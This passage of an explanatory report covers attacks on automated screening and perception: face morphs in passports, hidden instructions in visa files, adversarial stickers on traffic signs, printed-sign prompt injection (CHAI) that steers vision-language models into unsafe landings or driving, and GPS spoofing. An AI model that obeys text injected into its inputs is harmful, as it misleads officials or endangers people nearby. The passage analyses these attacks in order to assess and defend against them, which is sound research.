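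Mei Ngan of NIST told a workshop in May 2026 that even the most accurate face recognition algorithms are still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, leading developers' software had become much better at recognising people but hardly any better at resisting morphs. One likely reason is that developers train the software to tolerate changes in age, lighting and expression, and that tolerance also helps morphs pass.

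### What morph detectors catch

Some detectors examine only the suspect photo and look for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the eyes and nostrils. They can catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos, according to NIST, but only if their developers trained them on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall to well below 40%. A forger can also remove visible traces by touching up the photo or printing and scanning it.

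Other detectors compare the suspect photo with a known genuine one, such as a picture taken at the border. They look for differences in identity more than for traces of editing, so new morphing software affects them less. The best ones catch between 72% and 90% of morphs. In Ngan's example from May 2026, a leading detector caught about 72%, with one false alarm in every 100 unaltered photos.

As in résumé screening, that false alarm rate would be hard to accept because real cases are rare. If 100 of a million passport applications contained a morph, the detector would catch 72 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest applicants, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The summary table in NIST's *FATE MORPH*, its ongoing test of detectors, uses a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the same detector would still wrongly flag about 3,000 honest applicants and would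 miss more morphs.

Nobody knows how common morphs are, so choosing the detector's setting is partly guesswork. Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport office match the number of false alarms to what its staff can investigate. An office with 4,000 applications a day and time to investigate 20 would need a false alarm rate of 0.5% or less. At an airport gate, the detector adds its own false alarms to those of the face-matching software. One of the guide's suggestions is to make the face matching slightly less strict to compensate, although that could let more impostors through.

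It also sets out what to do when a photo is flagged. At a passport office, staff can compare the photo with the applicant's earlier passport photos and search for it in the whole database. An honest renewal should bring up the applicant's old photos with very high match scores. A morph tends to bring up photos with high but lower than normal scores, and those photos may show two different people. At the border, officers can take a fresh photo or check the traveller's fingerprints if the passport contains them. A low score isn't proof of fraud, since ageing, injury and poor photos also reduce it.

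Human checks aren't a reliable backup for automated face matching. EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026) reports research with more than 570 participants in which border guards comparing two photos were right 64.7% of the time on average, and face-comparison specialists 72.6%. If half of the pairs contained a morph, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes another study in which untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as photos of the fraudster, and telling them about morphing helped only a little.

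The most effective defence is to have an official take the applicant's photo, so that the applicant has no chance to submit a morph. The UK's visa application centres already did this at the time of Bolt's inspection, but Devine reports that identity checks through smartphone apps are increasingly replacing in-person appointments. Ngan and Grother consider unsupervised capture less trustworthy, even with a secure app.

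### Morphs found at real borders

Face morphing is known to have changed real decisions, unlike hidden text in research papers. Busch (2023), in *Morphing Attack Detection*, describes how German activists, as a protest in 2018, got the passport office to issue a genuine passport with a photo that blended a member of their group with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

Criminals have also used morphed photos. In September 2021 Slovenian police reported more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport in 12 months. Albanian citizens were using Slovenian passports as part of a paid service that took them to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. In cases like these, the passport office had already made the wrong decision before the police caught the fraud. We can't tell from these cases how many other travellers got through, or whether a gate or a person accepted them.

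Estimates of the total vary widely. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* says that European border inspectors have found over 1,000 such passports, but gives no source. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies from 19 countries, in which about half had never found a morph and the others had found between one and five each. The survey's total is therefore about 50 at most, little more than the Slovenian police found in one year, so it must have missed some of the places with the most cases.

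People, not software, discovered most of the morphs in the survey. This is consistent with people's poor results in experiments, because a border officer can also notice a strange route or question the traveller, while the people in the experiments had only the photos.

### False claims, forged papers and hidden instructions

An applicant who wants to mislead the sorting software can lie on the form. Under the UK's rule about the cost of the trip, someone who earns £20,000 and plans to spend £2,400 would fail the test because the trip would take 12% of their income. If they claim to earn £24,000, the share falls to 10% and they pass. If they also meet exactly two of the other three conditions, that one false number moves the case from complex to non-complex. The application then goes to a more junior official, though this doesn't guarantee a visa. As with an invented degree on a résumé, the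 remedy is to check the claimed income independently.

Forged documents are mostly a way to deceive the officer. The UK's database sorts cases using details from the application, so a forged bank statement probably wouldn't affect the sorting unless the applicant also put the false figure on the form. In two of the Croydon cases that inspectors examined, a verification team in Algiers had identified false bank documents, and officers refused both applications. Bolt warned that the Home Office could lose this kind of local knowledge as it moved decisions to the UK.

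AI makes forgeries easier to produce. Canada's immigration department has confirmed that it has encountered fraudulent applications generated with AI, but it wouldn't describe the techniques or say how many it had found (Alota, 2026, *AI Reshaping Canada’s Immigration Fraud Battle*). This shows that people have submitted such applications, but not that a forged document has ever passed an automated check.

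Canada also has software that looks for patterns in past fraud and uses them to flag new applications for further verification. It learns from cases in which officers have confirmed the fraud, so it should be good at recognising repeated schemes, but it can't learn from forgeries that officers never caught.

The risk of prompt injection in visa files is inferred from hiring and exam marking, where researchers have tested it. An LLM that summarises a visa file might follow an instruction typed into a form, which a decision tree can't do. Governments have begun to use LLMs for related work. According to its 2026 briefing note, the Canadian department uses generative AI to create summaries but doesn't allow such tools in support of decisions on applications. In 2025 the Home Office tried out an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. If hidden text made an LLM leave an awkward fact out of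 a summary, an officer who relied on the summary might never learn that fact.

A Canadian case in which nobody manipulated the file suggests that human review wouldn't always catch the error. In February 2026 the department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist, saying that her job duties didn't match the experience she claimed. Powell (2026), in *When AI gets it wrong*, relays the Toronto Star's report that the refusal letter described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to do. The letter said that generative AI had been used in the review and that an officer had verified the generated content. The department reopened the case at her lawyer's request.

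## Altered road signs and self-driving cars

A self-driving car acts without human review, but it gets more chances than a résumé screener to examine the same object. Its camera photographs a stop sign repeatedly as the car approaches, its map may already include the sign, and its other sensors may detect crossing traffic even if the camera misses the sign. An attack that works on one image therefore may not change what the car does.

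### From a camera image to the brakes

Companies build their driving software differently, but a traditional system works roughly like this:

1. Detection: a neural network searches each camera image and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, a vehicle or a person.
2. Classification: the same network or a second one labels what is in each box, for example as a stop sign.
3. Tracking: the software links the boxes from one image to the next, so a single wrong label has little effect.
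4. Fusion: the software combines the camera's results with a map and with other sensors, such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
5. Planning: the software chooses a path and a speed, and a controller steers and brakes.

A misread sign does the least harm when later stages of the driving software have other evidence of the danger. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign will still detect cross traffic and brake. This works only if the sensors detect the traffic in time, and a building on the corner could hide a fast car until it's too late. A misread speed limit is harder to correct because an empty road outside a school looks much the same whether the limit is 25 mph or 45 mph. The software would need a map to find the mistake.

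The stages after detection can defeat attacks that look powerful when the detector is tested alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which some attacks made the detector fail more than 70% of the time but did not affect the driving once the test included tracking, planning and control. It also cites a successful attack in which patches on the road surface made a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before a driver could react.

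### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed black and white stickers that made a neural network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They made the stickers look like graffiti because people are used to seeing it on road signs.

An adversarial example designed for one image often stops working when the camera moves. The team therefore had software search for a single pattern that would work from many positions, by making this total as small as possible:

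λ × (size of the change) + (penalty for colours a printer can't reproduce) + (average distance from the wrong answer the attacker wants)

The last term is an average over many pictures of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. It shrinks as the network becomes more confident that the stop sign is a speed limit sign. A larger λ favours smaller changes more strongly. The team also restricted the changes to a few areas of the sign, shaped to look like graffiti.

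The researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed some of the signs with a smartphone on a car travelling at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. They used two classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the speed limit they had chosen.

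| Alteration | Classifier | Still photos | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stickers that form words | American | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Stickers in abstract shapes | American | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers in abstract shapes | German | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

A majority vote over the video frames wouldn't have corrected the error, because most of the frames were misclassified. Some of the results were close, though. In one photo of the sign with abstract stickers, the American classifier gave "speed limit" a probability of 37% and "stop sign" 31%.

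The experiment made the attack easier than it would be on a real car. The researchers had full access to the classifiers and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The car carried the phone but didn't respond to the sign. The researchers compared the altered signs with clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary graffiti would cause a mistake.

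Finding a sign in a street scene is a different task from labelling a cropped picture of one. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this objection in its title. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their method to attack a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system under real driving conditions.

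### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested AI reviewers.) The few earlier tests on commercial cars had each covered only one model. The four models, labeled C1 to C4, were among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested.

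They tried three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including the later version of the sticker attack. They had no access to the software in the cars, so they developed each attack on two substitute models, which produced six altered versions of each sign. They drove each car past each version three times and counted an attack as successful if the sign didn't appear on the dashboard when it should have.

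| Car and sign | Attacks that worked, out of 6 | Does the car remember the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 0 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 0 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 0 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Those earlier rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. The sticker method had the lowest, 18.9%, but one of its two versions hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs.

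The last column refers to a design that the researchers discovered during the tests, in which a car stores a sign until it has passed the sign's position. Ordinary tracking stores an object for about three seconds at most. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there.

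This kind of memory makes a sign harder to hide but a false sign easier to introduce. Suppose a car gets *m* chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works on each chance with probability *x*. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time. To make the car detect a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. The probabilities are

hiding a real sign: *x*ᵐ

creating a false one: 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

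With five chances and *x* = 50%, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the false sign 97%.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation to reassess earlier attacks on stop signs. The attackers in this table had full access to the model:

| Method for hiding a sign | Average success per image | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the sticker method) | 57% | 7% |
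| SIB | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 48% | 5% |

The average for attacks on unfamiliar models fell from 39% to 13%. By the same calculation, false signs made with SIB would succeed against such models 64% of the time.

The formula treats each chance as independent. But a sticker that works from 20 metres will probably also work from 18, so the true success rate for hiding a sign could be well above the estimate. The results from the production cars fit this, since each attack worked either on all three runs or on none.

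Memory also can't explain most of the failures in those tests. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it had no memory for stop signs, and the only two successful attacks were on a car that did have memory. The simplest explanation is that the software in most of these cars differed too much from the substitute models. That protection could disappear if an attacker obtained the software or a close copy.

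The test conditions probably helped the cars as well. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed but would take less than 4 at 30 mph, leaving fewer chances to detect the sign. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, and none measured whether a car would brake.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

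They also didn't test false signs on the production cars, which is a significant gap because their own formula suggests that false signs are the greater danger. An attacker might not need an adversarial example, since a convincing copy of a real speed limit sign could fool any car that reads signs correctly, and human drivers too.

### Printed signs that act as instructions

The sign-recognition software in these cars chooses from a fixed list of signs, so it would not follow a sentence written on a piece of card. A vision-language model, an LLM that also accepts images, can interpret any words in view. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 such models, whose accuracy fell by 26% on average when the scene contained misleading text.

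Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, turned this weakness into a form of indirect prompt injection. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. Their attacker can put up a sign but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knows the vehicle's task and the developers' instructions to the model, and can practise on the same model beforehand.

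The method starts with an LLM suggesting short phrases. Software adds each phrase to a set of images, and the LLM uses the target model's answers to suggest better ones. A second search then tries combinations of phrase and colour and keeps those that work on the most images. The attacker can't know exactly what the vehicle's camera will capture, so one sign has to work from many views.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model, on three tasks:

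- A drone has to make an emergency landing and choose between an empty roof and a crowded one.
- DriveLM, a driving system, asks the model a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action, such as braking for pedestrians.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, has to find a particular police car.

They also printed signs for a small robot car in a university corridor. A second robot car blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The sign was either on the second car or beside it.

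The attack success rate here is the share of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, these are the rates on images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
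| Tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without a sign show how often the models made the same mistake without an attack. InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving answer for a third of those images, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made the mistake without a sign but was much easier to manipulate. The researchers think this is because it reads text better. If they're right, improving a model's reading could make it more vulnerable unless it also gets better at judging what to do with the text.

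The highest rate in the study's tables is 92.5%, for tracking, but the study's introduction and a 2026 UC Santa Cruz news release, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, both give 95.5%.

The robot car's rates seem to be based on the model's commands for individual photos, not actual collisions. In one case GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then took the sign as evidence that doing so was safe. The team also tested the landing task in a flight simulator, flying the drone along the same route with and without the sign. The drone always chose the safe roof without the sign, but landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs with it.

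The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. For the landing task on GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 6% of the time, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours 26%, and a well-chosen phrase in optimised colours 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the model's driving decision, so people nearby might not understand what a sign is for.

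Some of these signs contained false information rather than commands. In the landing task, the text was a false claim about the roof, and in the tracking task, an ordinary car had false police markings. These attacks are closer to data injection, which a filter for commands would miss.

Channel separation doesn't solve the problem either. Road signs, unlike résumés, are supposed to give instructions, so a car that treated all text in the street as data would ignore stop signs and road workers. UC Santa Cruz reports that the team plans to study how to authenticate written instructions. But Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works only where the people who may give instructions are known in advance, as in a household, and not on a public street. They conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation. For example, a car should refuse to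 drive into a pedestrian, whatever is written on a sign.

The experiments don't show that a robotaxi would follow such a sign. Both models were general-purpose, not trained specifically for driving, and are now old. Each driving image showed a single moment, so the software could not change its decision as the car moved. None of the systems tested had radar, lidar or a map to check the model's output against.

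### What other sensors can check

A representative of Mobileye, which supplies self-driving technology to carmakers, told Ismail that an attack like this would matter only if a car relied on a single model for both sensing and control. Mobileye combines several models and has separate safety checks. The company has an interest in saying this, but the argument is reasonable.

In Mobileye's example of a decision to brake, the system follows the camera and radar if they agree, and the lidar if they don't. This is a majority vote of the three sensors. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. An attacker who makes the camera wrong every time raises this to about 2%, because the majority is then wrong whenever the radar or the lidar also fails. The attack still fails about 98% of the time.

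The vote among the three sensors works for obstacles, because all three can detect them. It's less useful for signs, because radar can't read the number on a speed limit sign and lidar normally can't either. Mobileye's other check is a map built from data from many vehicles. If a new sign appears and other drivers ignore it, the system gives it less weight. But genuine temporary signs, for roadworks or an accident, are also new, and the first cars to reach them have no record of what other drivers did.

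Many ordinary cars may not have even that check. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the US offered sign recognition, but they found no evidence that 12 of those 13 used anything except a camera for it. The main protection in such a car is the driver, who can read the sign.

Extra cameras don't necessarily provide an independent check. Some systems estimate distance by comparing views from two cameras, and a repeated pattern can make it unclear which parts of the two pictures match. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black and white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge the distance to an obstacle badly enough to cause a collision. Lidar measures distance directly, so it could expose the error.

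Newer driving systems often replace the separate stages with one network that turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands, which removes some of the points where software could catch a mistake. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches on several such planners in simulation. On one recorded drive, a patch doubled the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%, which could mean as few as two collisions in six attempts instead of one. The paper also reports that one planner, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases with a patch, up from 4.9% without one. A planner whose training included altered images resisted the printed patches better but remained highly vulnerable to digital changes to the image.

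Vision-language models may also help defend cars against altered signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used one to train four smaller sign classifiers. The researchers put printed patches on a real 35 mph sign and tested each classifier on photos taken from four distances. Ordinary versions of the classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the versions trained with the vision-language model did so in 12. The sample is small, and the farthest photo was taken from only 4.6 metres, which a car at 35 mph covers in less than a third of a second. The patches were also designed to fool other models, so an attacker who targeted the new classifiers might do better.

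### Language models in cars on the road

In February 2026 a source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car was controlled solely by a vision-language model, which made sign injection a problem for the future. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that in September the Chinese carmaker XPENG began a full rollout of a vision-language-action model, a related type that also produces driving actions. This doesn't show that XPENG's cars would obey a printed sign, but it does mean that laboratory tests on GPT-4o are no longer enough and that someone should test cars people can buy.

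Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a vision-language model in a more limited role. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions, and a slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets rare situations. In a later blog post, Waymo (2026) calls the slower model's contributions "hints" and says such models are too slow and have too little spatial awareness to control a car in real time.

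If this works as described, a malicious sign might influence a hint, but the fast component would still detect a pedestrian in front of the car. The sign could do more damage where the hint matters most, such as at an unusual road closure where the sensors find two clear routes and only the text shows which one is allowed.

Companies disagree about how much to rely on a single network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo is criticising its competitors Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which are developing such systems. It was talking about safety in general, not attacks, but its reason, that these systems lack enough guardrails, applies to attacks too.

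### Deliberate attacks and ordinary errors

The studies of production cars and of printed instructions describe tests, and neither cites a crash caused by an altered sign. But people have used much simpler methods to change how real driverless cars behave. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes a man in Denver who stops Waymo taxis by pulling in front of them, then puts traffic cones around them and throws eggs. The cars stay put because their software treats cones as the edge of a no-go area.

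The software identifies the cones correctly, but they are false data because there are no roadworks. A rule to ignore cones would endanger real road workers. Waymo put the total cost of the incidents at about $2,000. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it believed that, without damage, no crime had occurred, though it was looking for a legal way to stop him.

A car that fails to stop could kill someone, whereas a stationary taxi is usually just a nuisance. Even so, ordinary errors are probably the larger danger currently, because they can happen on any journey without an attacker. In an extreme example, the robot car experiment, GPT-4o output a command to drive at the obstacle in 4% of photos with no sign in view, and InternVL did so in 17%. A model with that error rate shouldn't be in sole control of a car, even without attacks.

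Complete systems do far better. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares more than 170 million driverless miles, up to December 2025, with average human driving over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes of each type measured, which were crashes that set off an airbag, crashes that injured someone, and crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. This is the company's own comparison, but it covers crashes from any cause, so frequent attacks that hurt people would have made the results worse. It doesn't show how safe the cars would be if attacks became common.

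Attacks can also concentrate errors at one junction, whereas ordinary errors are scattered across a city. Suppose a city's self-driving cars pass 10 million stop signs a day and miss one in 100,000. They would miss 100 a day, many of them at empty junctions. Now suppose someone alters one sign that 500 of the cars pass each day. If the cars all run the same software and the attack works on it, that junction alone could have 500 misses a day, five times the city's normal total. The attacker can also choose a junction where a building hides the crossing traffic.

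A fleet operator could spot such a cluster quickly if its cars reported every mapped stop sign that their cameras missed. Each car could also use the map to slow down for a sign its cameras missed, whether the cause was a sticker, an overgrown hedge or low sun.

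## Flight plans and false position signals

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people. The plan was valid and nobody had tampered with it. The software was a conventional program that followed fixed rules, not AI. The failure still matters for automated screening because it shows what can happen when a system can't process one case and has no way to set it aside.

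Deliberate manipulation in aviation usually takes a different form, in which someone transmits false satellite signals that give an aircraft the wrong position.

### The plan that stopped the system

Airlines must file a flight plan before flying through controlled airspace. The plan gives the aircraft's type, speed and route, partly as a list of named positions called waypoints. In Europe the plans go to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol converts each plan to a European format, adds more waypoints and sends it to the countries on the route. NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, then uses a program called FPRSA-R to extract the UK part of the route for its controllers.

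The plan in question was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and it complied with the international rules. UK CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the aviation regulator appointed, describes what the software did with it:

1. It identified a waypoint called APSOV as the place where the flight would enter UK airspace.
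2. It looked for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so the airline's original plan didn't contain it, and the software rejected it.
3. It tried the next waypoint, ETRAT, and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and stopped.

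The backup system took over, received the same plan and stopped too. According to NATS (2023), the two waypoints were about 4,000 nautical miles apart, and both systems stopped within 20 seconds of receiving the plan. NATS also ruled out a cyberattack.

The combination was so rare that it hadn't occurred in the more than 15 million plans the software had processed since 2018, and NATS lists six features of the plan that had to coincide. But rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint codes, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out that logic when it wrote the program. Both companies say that testing couldn't reasonably have revealed the exact scenario, but the panel expected them to test NATS's written requirement.

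### Almost six hours without automatic processing

| UK time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The main and backup systems stop |
| 08:59 | Engineers try to restart the software |
| 10:12 | A specialist who has been helping remotely agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:32 | The four hours of stored flight data run out |
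| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells NATS how to isolate the plan |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting didn't help, because the plan was still waiting in the queue. The system that delivered plans to FPRSA-R removed each one only after FPRSA-R confirmed receiving it, and FPRSA-R stopped before confirming this one. Every time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the same plan arrived and stopped FPRSA-R again. The engineers had set up a separate queue to hold back new plans, but didn't know this plan was outside it. NATS waited four hours before calling the manufacturer, which knew how the two systems worked together and found the remedy within 20 minutes of the first call.

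Meanwhile, staff entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. According to UK CAA, NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to replace 80% of the software's capacity. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the panel agreed that hiring so many people wasn't justified.

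Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* gives estimates that about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 faced delays of more than three hours, and another 300,000 had shorter delays. According to NATS, airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights on the day of the failure. Another 575 left late, by almost two hours on average. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure.

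NATS first added filters to catch any plan with the same combination of features. It permanently corrected the software on the night of 18–19 September.

### A backup with the same flaw

The backup had its own hardware, power supply, data feed and room, which protects well against a computer breaking down. If each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, and the breakdowns are independent, both will fail on the same day once in a million days on average. But the two computers ran identical software, so a flight plan that stopped one would also stop the other. Two copies of an AI model have a similar weakness, which is a reason to make a guard model different from the model it protects.

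Running different software on the backup would have reduced this risk. NATS does that for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but told the panel that developing and approving a second program is expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that uses different backup software for flight plans.

The software was designed to stop in such cases because controllers use flight data to keep aircraft apart, and a wrong route on a controller's screen could be more dangerous than a missing one. NATS also argued that the software couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many were. The manufacturer added that discarding a plan could corrupt later messages that amend it.

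These arguments justify keeping the bad plan away from controllers, but not stopping every other plan. The panel concluded that the design should have isolated data that would stop the system. A week after the failure, NATS had acknowledged that removing the single message would have been better. Staff could then have handled that flight by hand while the software processed the rest. The manufacturer also agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the main system.

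### How a false position enters an aircraft

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites at known positions. It multiplies each travel time by the speed of light to get a distance, and calculates its position from the distances. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes a distance by about 300 metres, so someone who transmits counterfeit signals with different timing can shift the calculated position.

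*GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) distinguishes spoofing from jamming, in which a stronger signal drowns out the satellites. Crews usually notice jamming because the receiver can't produce a position, whereas a spoofed receiver still produces one that may look normal.

The error then spreads, because several systems use the same position. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists the possible effects on each:

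| System | Normal use of satellite data | Possible effect of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computer | Follows the planned route | Navigates from a wrong position, or loses satellite navigation |
| Terrain warning | Compares the position with a stored map of the ground | Warns about terrain that isn't there, or doesn't warn about terrain that is |
| ADS-B, which broadcasts the aircraft's position | Shows controllers and other aircraft where it is | Reports a false position |
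| Text messages between pilots and controllers | Uses satellite time | Stops working |

If an aircraft is at 8,000 feet over the sea but false signals place it among 9,000-foot mountains, its terrain system may trigger a warning to climb when the pilots don't need to. The reverse error is more dangerous, because an aircraft among the mountains may get no warning if its computer places it over the sea. Terrain systems also have a simpler alarm that uses a radio beam to measure height above the ground. This alarm doesn't need satellites, but it gives less notice of a steep slope ahead because the beam points down. Pilots who have had several false alarms may also hesitate over a real one.

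The effects can continue after the attack ends. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference.

### What the incident figures count

IATA's most consistent figures come from data that aircraft recorded automatically, so they don't depend on pilots filing reports. They show how often aircraft lost the GPS signal:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
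|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate of signal loss doubled in four years, but most of the rise came before 2025. These figures include losses from any cause and don't measure spoofing separately. IATA is still developing a way to do that.

The published figures for spoofing are hard to reconcile. According to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), spoofing incidents in 2025 were up 193% on 2023, and jamming was up 67%. A year earlier, Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quoted IATA's director general as saying that spoofing rose 500% between 2023 and 2024. If both figures measured the same thing, 100 incidents in 2023 would have become 600 in 2024 and 293 in 2025, so spoofing would have halved in a year. They probably measured different things, so neither percentage is a safe measure of the trend.

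Other counts vary because they cover different places and use different methods. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites industry data showing more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024, and reports of suspected spoofing on more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026. India requires airlines to report interference, and GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* gives India's total as 1,951 cases in the two years to November 2025. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) cites figures from a pilots' association showing 4 reported disruptions in the continental US in 2020, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

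The American figures probably miss many cases. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US government's audit office (GAO), found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't detect spoofing as it happens and investigates only after someone reports a problem. FAA officials cited budget constraints. GAO made nine recommendations and thinks the FAA should start with a full assessment of the threats.

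Interference has also spread beyond war zones. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes a disruption on 9 November 2026 in Dutch and surrounding airspace.

IATA identifies military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. These forces are probably often targeting drones and missiles, and nearby airliners receive the same signals. In the other cases of manipulation so far, by contrast, the person who changes the input usually wants a particular decision about a particular case.

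### How crews check a position

Crews can catch a false position by comparing it with other sources. IATA recommends several steps:

- Before the flight, the crew checks for warnings of interference and for routes and landing procedures that don't need satellites.
- In the air, the crew compares the satellite position with ground radio beacons, the view outside, and the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movement from a known starting point.
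- Before troubleshooting, the crew confirms the aircraft's location with air traffic control.
- If the positions disagree, the crew switches to the other systems or follows headings from a controller who can see the aircraft on radar.

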